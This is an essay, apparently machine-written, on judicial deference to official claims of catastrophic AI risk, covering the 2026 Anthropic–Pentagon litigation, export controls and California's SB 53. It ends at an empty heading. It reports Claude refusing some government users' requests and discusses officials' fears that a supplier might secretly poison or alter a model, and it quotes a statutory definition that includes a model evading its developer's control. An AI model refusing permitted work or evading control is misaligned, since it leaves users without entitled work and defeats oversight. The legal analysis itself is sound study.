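# How far courts should defer to official claims of catastrophic AI risk

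## What a court is asked to review, and what deference means

Judicial deference to official claims of catastrophic AI risk is the extra weight a court gives to a government's judgment that an artificial intelligence system could cause mass deaths or very large economic losses. The issue arises when a government restricts a system on that ground and someone asks a judge to undo the restriction. An AI restriction is any binding government limit on building, releasing, exporting, buying or using an AI system. The official claim is a government body's stated reason for the restriction, namely that the system or its supplier poses a given danger. An adjudicator is any court, tribunal or panel that is independent of the body whose decision it reviews. American examples include two federal court rulings in 2026 on the government's exclusion of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

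### How a restriction reaches a judge

Some restrictions come from agencies that buy software. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit described how this works under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The head of an agency may bar a supplier from the agency's contracts and subcontracts, but must first find in writing that this is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond beforehand, but the agency can delay both if its head finds an urgent national-security interest. Once notified, the supplier has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the only court that can hear the challenge. Others with a stake in the Anthropic case, including retired military officers and employees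 of OpenAI and Google, took part only by filing briefs.

Under its export controls, the Department of Commerce keeps an Entity List of foreign parties that generally may not receive American exports. A regulation lets officials list a company if they have reasonable cause to believe, from "specific and articulable facts", that it is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to national security or foreign policy. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, Judge Gregory Katsas (2022) applied that regulation to a Chinese spinning mill. A listed company can petition the department for removal, but Moloney (2025) describes the listings as often opaque and slow, with limited judicial review.

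A legislature can also impose the limit itself, and a developer can then sue to block the statute. Elon Musk's company xAI did so when California began requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. A district judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026, and xAI appealed (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026, *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*). Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider another route, a licensing agency whose approval a developer would need before training or releasing a model. They think this would require new legislation from Congress.

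In most challenges to an American agency's decision, the judge works from the administrative record, the file of evidence and reasons that the official had at the time. The agency compiles and certifies this file. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California followed an older case in asking whether the evidence in the record "permitted the agency to make the decision it did". The challenger carries the burden of persuasion. The judge does not hold a trial on whether the AI system is in fact dangerous. Judges sometimes consider evidence from outside the record. Lin admitted an outside email because it bore on pretext (a stated reason that is not the real one), and judges often allow outside evidence on constitutional claims.

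A challenger who wins may still face the restriction, because a court can send a decision back to the agency (a remand) without cancelling it (vacatur). A court can also issue an injunction, which forbids officials to carry out the measure, or a declaration that the measure is unlawful. Before final judgment, it can grant interim relief, a temporary order that suspends or preserves a measure until the case ends. The usual form is a preliminary injunction. To get one, the challenger must show that it is likely to succeed, that irreparable harm is likely without the order, that the balance of hardships is in its favour, and that the order would serve the public interest.

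### What deference is

Deference means giving an official's judgment weight because of who made it, beyond the weight justified by its stated reasons. Legal scholars disagree about what counts as deference. Horwitz, in *Three Facts of Deference*, describes it as a decision-maker substituting someone else's judgment for its own, so a judge who gives the official's view some weight but still rules the other way has not deferred. Lawson and Seidman (2019), in *Deference*, treat merely considering another body's decision as enough. That seems too loose to be much use with AI restrictions, since any judge who reads the file has considered the decision.

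Deference is the extra weight a judge gives a claim because an agency made it. Suppose an agency's memo predicts that a model will let unskilled people break into power grids, and the judge finds the test results behind it convincing. If the same memo from an unknown graduate student would have convinced her equally, she has not deferred. The extra weight might rest on legal authority, because the legislature gave the decision to this official, or on knowledge, because the official has seen things the judge has not. A judge can also defer after forming her own view or instead of forming one. Dotan (2019) calls the first "disagreement deference" and the second "avoidance deference". Dotan's example of avoidance is *Chevron*, the rule under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute until the Supreme Court abandoned it in 2024.

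A court that lacks jurisdiction, the legal power to hear the claim, leaves the restriction in place, which can look like deference. But a judge who dismisses a case because Congress has barred courts from hearing it is obeying Congress and has not weighed the official's forecast. The review essay *Deferring*, on a book by the legal theorist Philip Soper, also distinguishes deference from obedience.

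Export controls come close to this. Section 4821 in govinfo's *Title 50* exempts them, with two exceptions, from the judicial-review sections of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute for challenging federal agencies. The exemption closes the ordinary way of suing but leaves ultra vires review, a check on officials who plainly exceed their powers. Katsas called this review "essentially a Hail Mary pass", quoting an earlier decision, and added "an additional layer of deference" because the statute touched foreign policy and national security. The spinning mill therefore faced two separate obstacles, one from Congress's decision to close the ordinary route and the other from the identity of the official.

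Judges may also decline a remedy without endorsing the decision. Lin cites a case in which the Ninth Circuit left a defective environmental decision in force because striking it down could have caused regional blackouts. Refusing interim relief does not endorse a decision either. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that a D.C. Circuit panel refused in April 2026 to suspend Anthropic's exclusion while calling the legal questions "novel and difficult". Still, the panel showed some deference when weighing the harms. It also said it would not lightly override the department's security judgments during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

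### The five parts of an official claim

Officials tend to present a danger as a single claim. It has at least five parts, and a judge may have grounds to defer on one of them and none on another. Take an invented case in which a commerce ministry orders a developer to withdraw a model for fear of cyberattacks:

1. The meaning of the statute: officials read their power over "dangerous exports" as reaching a model that foreign customers use only through a website.
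2. Past and present facts: officials report that in March their testers got the model to break into a copy of a hospital network.
3. The forecast: officials predict a one-in-fifty chance that, if the model stays available, someone will use it within a year to shut down a national payment system.
4. The choice of how much risk to accept: officials decide that one in fifty is too high, though they would live with one in a thousand.
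5. The fit between risk and measure: officials conclude that only full withdrawal will do, because identity checks on customers would stop too few attackers.

Real disputes contain the same parts. The spinning mill's main argument was about the meaning of the statute, specifically whether it allowed Commerce to list companies for human-rights abuses at all, which no fact about the mill could settle. Whether Anthropic had backdoor access to its models once the military had installed them was a question of present fact, and by the end of the California case nobody disputed that it had none. The Entity List regulation allows officials to rely on forecasts, since they can act on a significant risk of future involvement. The written finding about less intrusive measures concerns fit.

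The choice of how much risk to accept is harder to spot, because officials often combine it with the forecast. A 2026 Pentagon memo called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". "Threat" is a prediction and "unacceptable" is a value judgment. A judge might reasonably ask for evidence for the prediction but leave the value judgment to elected governments. Expertise in network security helps with the facts and the forecast, but it gives no obvious advantage in deciding how many lost hospital-days a useful product is worth.

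### The scale of standards

A standard of review is the rule that says how wrong a decision must be before the adjudicator may set it aside. From the most lenient to the most demanding, the main ones are roughly these:

| Standard | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| No review | Nothing, because the court does not consider the claim |
| Ultra vires review | That it broke no clear and mandatory limit on its powers |
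| Rationality test | Some rational link between the measure and a legitimate aim |
| Reasoned-decision review | That it considered the relevant evidence and explained its choice |
| Proportionality | That the measure serves a legitimate aim, is suitable and necessary for it, and costs no more than it is worth |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest, and a measure that directly advances it and goes no further than necessary |
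| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a measure narrowly tailored to it |
| Fresh review | Its whole case anew, with no credit for having already decided |

The line on ultra vires review is slightly simplified, since the challenger has to prove the breach. In American law, reasoned-decision review is mostly called "arbitrary and capricious" review. Under the formula Lin applied, an agency fails it if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or gives an explanation too implausible to be attributed to expertise. Proportionality review is more common in European courts. Lawyers call fresh review "de novo".

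The order is approximate. An agency with little evidence can lose a case under reasoned-decision review that it would have won under proportionality with better evidence. Strict scrutiny and fresh review also differ in kind, because strict scrutiny raises what the government has to prove, while fresh review replaces the agency's conclusion with the court's. A judge could apply strict scrutiny to a ban on publishing a model and still take the official forecast on trust, in which case the stricter standard would make little difference.

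The standard a court applies can decide the case, and disputed science can affect which standard that is. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a lenient American test for laws that make companies disclose facts about their products. The test covers only disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". Courts have struck down compulsory cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate as controversial because scientists disagreed about the risk. Yet in 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's warning about radiation from mobile phones, despite disagreement over the danger. Courts could plausibly uphold or strike down a compulsory warning about catastrophic AI risk.

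The standard is even higher for secrecy. Mark and Scher argue that a scheme to classify AI research would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication, which American courts presume unconstitutional. They write that the government would have to show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety to defend one. A danger that officials expect in several years' time might not qualify as immediate, even if it is direct and irreparable.

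### Why extreme-risk forecasts are hard to review

An extreme-risk forecast predicts a catastrophic event that has few or no precedents from which to compute a frequency. Insurers can price house fires because houses burn every day, but nobody has a comparable count of catastrophes caused by AI. A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence of how large the risk is. If the yearly chance were constant, ten such years would be compatible with any yearly chance from zero to about 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

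Without a frequency, the forecaster needs a model of how the harm would come about. In a cyberattack, the steps might be that a criminal group gets access to an AI system, gets decisive help from it, and overcomes the defenders. An analyst who puts each step at one half (given the steps before it) gets an overall chance of one in eight. Another who puts each at one tenth gets one in a thousand. Neither set of inputs looks absurd, and experts disagree about AI risk at least this much. A judge who can follow the multiplication still has no way to choose the inputs.

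The administrative record also stops at the date of the decision, while AI systems, attackers and defences keep changing. Even on an expedited schedule, the D.C. Circuit heard argument in Anthropic's case in May 2026 and ruled in late September. By the time a court rules, the danger may have grown, or rival developers may have released equally capable models, so that withdrawing one achieves little. Mark and Scher worry about delay at the agency, since the procedures that give a judge something to review also slow the agency down.

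Probably the deepest difficulty is that no ordinary observation refutes a small probability. Suppose officials put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100 and the developer puts it at 1 in 10,000. A year without a catastrophe is then 0.9999/0.99, or about 1.01, times as likely on the developer's figure as on the officials'. Ten such years raise the ratio to about 1.10, which moves a judge who began at even odds to about 52 percent in the developer's favour. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 300 years. A catastrophe would be strong evidence for the officials, but a court cannot wait for one. Once the model is off the market, a quiet year is even weaker evidence of what would have happened had it stayed.

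### A catastrophe as a statute defines it

Statutes set their own thresholds. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, is a disclosure law that the state enacted in September 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

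- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model is a broadly capable model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information already publicly available in similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm done in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. These are the thresholds as enacted. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), the neighbouring section on penalties, shows no amendment since the 2025 act. From January 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update who and what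 counts as "frontier", but that duty does not cover the casualty and damage figures.

An earlier draft before the California Assembly set the casualty figure at more than 100 people. Legislators chose the lower number, and no expert could have told them which was correct. Because they set no number for likelihood, "foreseeable and material" could describe a one-in-ten chance or a one-in-ten-thousand chance, and someone would have to decide which.

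The definition's wording can also produce surprising results. It covers the danger in the invented case if the withdrawn model would attack a payment system on its own and cause large enough losses. It probably doesn't cover the danger if criminals would direct the model at every step, however large the losses, because the item on cyberattacks applies only when there is no meaningful human oversight, and the item on expert help covers only weapons. A judge could settle that point by reading the statute, without assessing how likely the attack is.

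## The American AI disputes of 2026

The federal government restricted Anthropic twice in 2026. In March the Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems, saying it could not rely on the supplier. In June the Department of Commerce ordered the company to get approval before letting foreign nationals use its two most advanced models. The June order comes closer to an official claim of catastrophic risk, but the detailed rulings come from the Pentagon dispute.

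### The letter of June 12

On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter imposing a licence requirement on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), this was an unprecedented use of export-control law because it covered the mere use of a model. Anthropic then withdrew both models for every user, Americans included. Online services rarely know their users' nationality, so a rule about foreigners can easily end up restricting everyone. Both models returned on July 1.

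Officials gave the public little information. The public learned of the letter from Anthropic, not the government, and the Cato Institute (2026) called the secrecy incompatible with the rule of law when a decision might cut off millions of people. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, made the plainest public statement of the danger. He defended the order as keeping people away from a "cyber weapon", according to Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026).

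Commerce cited two legal powers. A regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets it tell a particular company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military-intelligence bodies. A statute, 50 U.S.C. 4817, directs the government to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, and allows interim controls by individual notice. Neither provision requires officials to state how likely the harm is or how large it would be.

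The legal basis also fits Sacks's explanation badly. The regulation is about who receives the item, but a cyber weapon is dangerous in anyone's hands, and a licence rule for foreign nationals would not cover an American criminal. If the worry was foreign spies, a rule covering every foreign national looks very broad. A judge would need to know which danger Commerce meant before asking whether the restriction suited it, and would also want to know what had changed by July 1.

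President Trump had recently signed an executive order rejecting any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Reason objected that the promise means nothing if models released without clearance can face severe restrictions. The same order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. OpenAI, for instance, limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

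That refusal would make any later court case harder. Judges can hold officials to their own published rules, as Judge Lin did in the Pentagon dispute, but a challenger can hardly invoke rules it has never seen. A developer that delays a release at officials' request may also have no order to challenge.

### Whether using a model is an export

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exporting includes sending an item out of the country and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States (a "deemed export"). Someone in Toronto who types a question into Fable 5 gets back text. The model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. So Commerce needs to show either that the text contains controlled technology or that using a model amounts to receiving the model.

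An essay published by the Harvard Law Review gives reasons to doubt both. Commerce's letter put the licence requirement on the models themselves. It did not refer to individual outputs or name any controlled items that the models might produce. Outputs do not exist until someone requests them, so a foreign user has at most potential access to future outputs. The Commerce bureau that runs export controls has said that potential access is not a release.

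Commerce could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items instead. According to the essay, this is unlikely because the entry that would have covered model weights was to come from a Biden-era rule, which the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind.

The government can reply that the Act's definition lists what exporting "includes", which leaves room for other cases, and that a foreign intelligence service that can query a model all day gets much of the benefit of owning it. This is a serious policy argument, but it seems a strained reading of "export", since by the same logic any consulting service that an American firm sells to a foreigner would be an export.

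### What a court could review

In an ordinary case against an agency, the challenger might well win on the meaning of "export", since American judges now interpret statutes for themselves. But export controls are exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, so the challenger cannot bring an ordinary case, as the spinning mill found. Courts can still review whether Commerce exceeded its legal powers (ultra vires review), but showing that it chose the weaker of two possible readings would probably not be enough.

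The exemption has a greater effect on review of the facts. Without reasoned-decision review, judges don't ask whether Commerce considered the relevant evidence about cyberattacks, or whether checks on suspicious accounts would have been enough. Challengers can probably still bring constitutional claims, including a free-speech claim if a model's output counts as speech. Those claims could require a court to examine the evidence to some degree, but only after the challenger had shown that a constitutional right was at stake.

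Timing can also prevent courts from reviewing a restriction. Legion Legaltech sued the United States in the federal district court in Washington on June 23, and eight days later the models were available again. Courts normally dismiss a request to lift a restriction that has already ended, unless the restriction is likely to return. Officials could therefore impose a short restriction, do considerable harm to a business, and withdraw it before a judge had examined the danger. The rulings in the Pentagon dispute do not address the June letter.

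The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that safety reviews be carried out by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that already tests frontier models under agreements with developers. Commerce could then restrict a model only on the centre's written finding. That finding would give a judge something to review, which is a real advantage over the June letter. However, the Atlantic Council acknowledges that companies may stop sharing information with a tester whose findings can be used to restrict their models. The centre also lacks money and a confirmed director.

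### How the Pentagon came to exclude Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The undisputed history appears in Judge Lin's August ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn officials asked it to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet run autonomous weapons reliably.

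On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply-chain risk. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced on X that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page risk memo on March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3.

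The designation rested on distrust of Anthropic as a supplier. Michael no longer trusted the company and feared it would disable or alter its software during a military operation. Such interference could kill people, but nobody in the government forecast mass deaths from Claude, and the warnings about dangerous AI in this dispute came mostly from Anthropic. The rulings are therefore only indirect evidence of how a court would treat a forecast of extreme risk.

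### Two statutes

Hegseth acted under two separate statutes, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief, and the company had to sue in two courts. It filed both cases on March 9. Section 3252 of Title 10 went to Lin in California, together with the president's order and Hegseth's post. The D.C. Circuit took only the exclusion under section 4713 of Title 41, part of the 2018 supply-chain law described earlier. The two texts look alike but differ in ways that turned out to matter:

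| | Section 3252 (California) | Section 4713 (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" | The same, plus extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
| With what effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" |
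| What systems | National security systems | A wider class of information technology |
| Notice to the supplier | Not in the statute, though the Constitution may require it | Beforehand, unless an urgent interest justifies delay |
| Less intrusive measures | Officials must find in writing that none is reasonably available | The same |

### The refusal of a stay in April

On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction against all the measures before her. On April 8, however, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion. From then on, civilian agencies could use Claude again while the Pentagon's exclusion remained in force.

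The D.C. Circuit decided the April motion on the balance of harms, without reaching the merits. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable loss, since the company could not recover the money even if it won. But it treated the loss as almost entirely financial. Anthropic had not shown that it had stopped speaking, and some evidence suggested that the publicity had brought it customers. The judges weighed this loss against the burden of making the military keep an "unwanted vendor" during an active conflict. They did not ask how likely Claude was to fail in an operation.

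The panel told both sides to explain in their briefs whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them.

Lin assessed the harms differently. She relied on Anthropic's estimate that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and on a brief from 38 people in the AI field who said that the measures discouraged professional debate. She added that the government had shown no harm from five months under her injunction. But the Pentagon's separate exclusion stayed in force for most of those months, so that period provides little evidence about the risk of leaving Claude in military systems permanently.

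### The "black box"

Michael had written that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or back doors. Anthropic answered in sworn statements that once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or switch it off, and cannot see what users type. Anthropic also said that the model does not change by itself, and that replacing it means training a new one, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it. The government offered no evidence against any of this.

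The official account of the danger then changed. On March 17 Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped the shutdown claim and discussed only updates. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude.

Lin accepted that AI models are opaque but found that this proved little about Anthropic. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and many software suppliers could try to slip something harmful into an update. Officials had not explained why their own testing would miss it. That left the government's distrust of Anthropic, and she found no articulable reason to suspect that the company would commit sabotage.

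The D.C. Circuit started from Anthropic's own description of its product. The company trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and follow a written set of principles, and these restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The majority therefore did not need to find a hidden back door to rule against Anthropic. The company openly influences each new version, and the judges wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

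The courts also drew different conclusions from similar incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem, and that nobody at the agency had suspected malice. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Lin saw this as a single question unaccompanied by any action, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. The D.C. Circuit thought the episode left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed.

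Both readings are reasonable answers to different questions. A refusal that the supplier discloses and repairs is reassuring if the worry is secret sabotage, but it counts against the software, whatever the reason for it, if the worry is whether the software will do what a commander orders.

### Retaliation

Anthropic claimed in both courts that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for speaking publicly. Under the test Lin applied, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions. Officials then had to prove that they would have acted the same way without that speech, not just that they could have.

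Lin found the motive in the officials' own words. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" in his post, and Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. She found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the file from before the contract talks became public.

The government replied that Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that officials acted only once it refused the contract term. This is a fair point about timing. Lin answered that the restrictions had been in place for two years, while officials praised Claude and gave the company security clearances. She also noticed that the government's theory had changed. If the danger was that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said, accepting the contract term would not have removed it.

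Officials' conduct also suggested that they did not believe their own description of the company. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a deal. Later in the spring the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. These facts do not show that the company was safe, but a judge can assess whether officials believed their own claims without any expertise in AI. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext, relying partly on the Supreme Court's rejection of a contrived reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. Just Security has since examined how that precedent fits with the Court's deference in national-security cases.

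The D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found no causal link between that speech and the company's exclusion. In the court's view, the Pentagon excluded it for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential. This conclusion fits the majority's view of the risk, because a supplier that accepted the term would have given up the restrictions that made it a risk.

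Some of the disagreement arises because the courts reviewed different measures. Lin reviewed the president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, and the government conceded that the ban on all commercial dealings had no basis in statute. Measures that go so far beyond military systems are easier to explain as punishment. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion, although that exclusion also rested largely on Michael's memo.

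### Notice and a chance to reply

Anthropic received notice of the designations on March 4, after they had taken effect. It received the supporting documents on March 19, after it had sued.

Lin held that the Constitution required the government to notify Anthropic before acting, because the government had damaged the company's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work without showing an emergency. The Pentagon decides when to install any future model, so it had time to notify Anthropic and hear its reply before acting on a concern about future models. She thought a reply would have mattered, because Michael's memo relied on a mistake about the technology that Anthropic could easily have corrected.

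She also found that the Pentagon had breached its own procedures. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, whose post was research and engineering, wrote it himself while negotiating with the company he was assessing. All six notices to Congress also omitted the required discussion of less intrusive measures.

The D.C. Circuit held that any failure to give advance notice under section 4713 was harmless. Anthropic had responded after March 19, and Hegseth had turned down its request for reconsideration on June 3. Because the company had "already mounted a failed challenge", it could not show that an earlier chance to reply would have helped. The majority also accepted that the need to move quickly allowed the Pentagon to hear from the company afterwards.

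The argument about harmless error seems weak. An official who has announced a decision in public has a stake in it, and Hegseth had ended his February post with "This decision is final." His refusal in June is therefore poor evidence of what he would have decided before committing himself. In August the D.C. Circuit had itself declined to presume that earlier notice would have made no difference, in a case about a company the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company", and Lin relied on that ruling. The majority's point about urgency is harder to dismiss, since the United States was in an active military conflict when the panel considered the stay in April, but the Pentagon weakened that point by allowing itself 180 days to remove the software.

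### What the statutes explain, and what deference explains

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252, which has a narrower definition than the one the circuit applied. That difference explains much of the split. Section 3252 requires an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system, so officials need some reason to expect sabotage, and Lin found none. Under the broader definition, the majority held, "any person" can "manipulate" a product with the best of motives, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". On that reading, officials can prove most of their case from Anthropic's account of its own training and hardly need to forecast anything.

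The majority based this reading on the words of the statute. A judge who did not defer to the Pentagon at all could have reached the same result, so the reading was not obviously deferential either.

The requirement on less intrusive measures gives a better comparison, because its wording is almost identical in the two statutes. Lin found no sign in the file that officials had considered alternatives, only a bare statement that none was available. She inferred that Hegseth had stated the conclusion without making the reasoned determination that section 3252 requires. She also pointed out that the Pentagon could have used its ordinary purchasing powers to drop Claude, with Anthropic's help. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth had preferred "a clean break" to the delay and uncertainty of examining every contractor's use of Claude. If simplicity is enough, officials have much more room and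 the requirement excludes very little, because almost any total ban is simpler than a partial one.

The comparison is imperfect because the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a record that extended to the June refusal to reconsider. Comparing the constitutional disputes raises a similar problem, because the First and Fifth Amendment challenges in the two cities concerned different measures.

The government told Lin that predictions about supply-chain risk lay within its special expertise and called for the most deferential review. Lin answered that even with maximum deference, nothing in the file brought Anthropic within the statutory definition. She accepted that courts owe deference on national security but, quoting the Supreme Court, said that such concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion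 because balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the Secretary's responsibility. On that account, the court deferred to the Secretary's legal authority more than to the Secretary's knowledge. Such deference applies most naturally to deciding how much uncertainty a military should accept, and less to a claim about what Anthropic is technically able to do.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he agrees that "national security" must not end judicial review, but says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. He is right that this uncertainty is a real problem. It is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to do, but calling the company a potential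 saboteur needs further evidence.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the September ruling on the meaning of section 4713. According to Bot Mutiny, "manipulate" seemed to her to mean subversive and deceptive acts because it appeared in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded that Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on how customers use its product. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition, but this appears to be a mistake, since the quoted passages contradict it.

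She added that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaces Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same designation.

The majority has the stronger textual argument, because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law had "adversary", and presumably intended the change to matter. But Henderson's reading is more workable. Practically every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so a definition that covers all such training would not distinguish a dangerous supplier from a safe one. The Secretary could then choose among suppliers for reasons other than the danger they pose.

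### The appeals

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. The petition was still pending on November 20. That day, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

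In the California case, the government had appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit in April, without asking for an emergency stay. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and the September judgment removed the reason for the pause. Unless a higher court intervenes, both Lin's judgment against the section 3252 designation and the D.C. Circuit's judgment for the section 4713 exclusion can stand, which leaves Anthropic outside the Pentagon's supply chain.

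## The view that courts should defer strongly to security officials

In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit left it to the Secretary of War to balance the risks. Judges have long done much the same in security cases. Supporters of this practice think a court should ask little more than whether the official had a rational basis for seeing a danger. They accept that officials misjudge threats, but think judges would do so more often or with worse consequences.

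### Four premises and a theory

Most of the argument appears in an opinion that Justice Robert Jackson wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court in 1948, oddly enough in a dispute between two companies over an overseas air route. Turner (2009), in *The Constitutional Foundation for Fact Deference in National Security Cases*, quotes it at length. There are four premises:

1. Officials have information that courts lack. Jackson wrote that the president receives intelligence reports that "are not and ought not to be published to the world". Turner adds that officials cannot share some of it even with a judge. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, the United States held back from condemning it for several days because Argentina was running a covert operation against Nicaragua. A judge ruling on the public facts could have wrecked that operation without knowing it existed.
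2. Assessing a threat is prediction, not fact-finding. Jackson said that foreign-policy decisions "involve large elements of prophecy". A trial is a good way to establish who fired a gun last March and a poor way to establish who will fire one next March.
3. Officials answer to voters for failure. If a federal judge lifts a restriction and an attack follows, nobody can vote the judge out.
4. Courts are slow, and they slow officials down. Every hour that an expert spends reviewing documents for a lawsuit, Turner writes, is an hour lost to preventing the next attack.

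Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, developed the best-known theory of this kind after the attacks of September 11, 2001. *Accommodating emergencies* (2003) contrasts "strict enforcement", which keeps constitutional rules the same in a crisis, with "accommodation", which relaxes them. Posner and Vermeule care about how much judges defer, not which doctrine they use to do it. A court could switch to a rationality test once it finds an emergency, or it could keep its usual test and give the government's interest more weight. Either way, the reasoning is that fast and forceful action prevents more harm as the threat grows, so a violation of rights that would be intolerable in normal times may be justified.

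Critics reply that the executive keeps some of its extra power after each emergency, and that frightened people support bad policies. Posner and Vermeule answer that nobody has identified a mechanism that would let executive power rise but stop it from falling. They think technological and demographic change better explains the growth of the executive. They also think the evidence for the panic theory is weak. *Emergencies and Democratic Failure* argues that governments are no more likely to abuse minorities or foreigners in an emergency than at other times, and that courts are less able to correct the abuse during one. Their book *Terror in the Balance* says judges should uphold an emergency measure if it has any rational basis.

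### Four American cases

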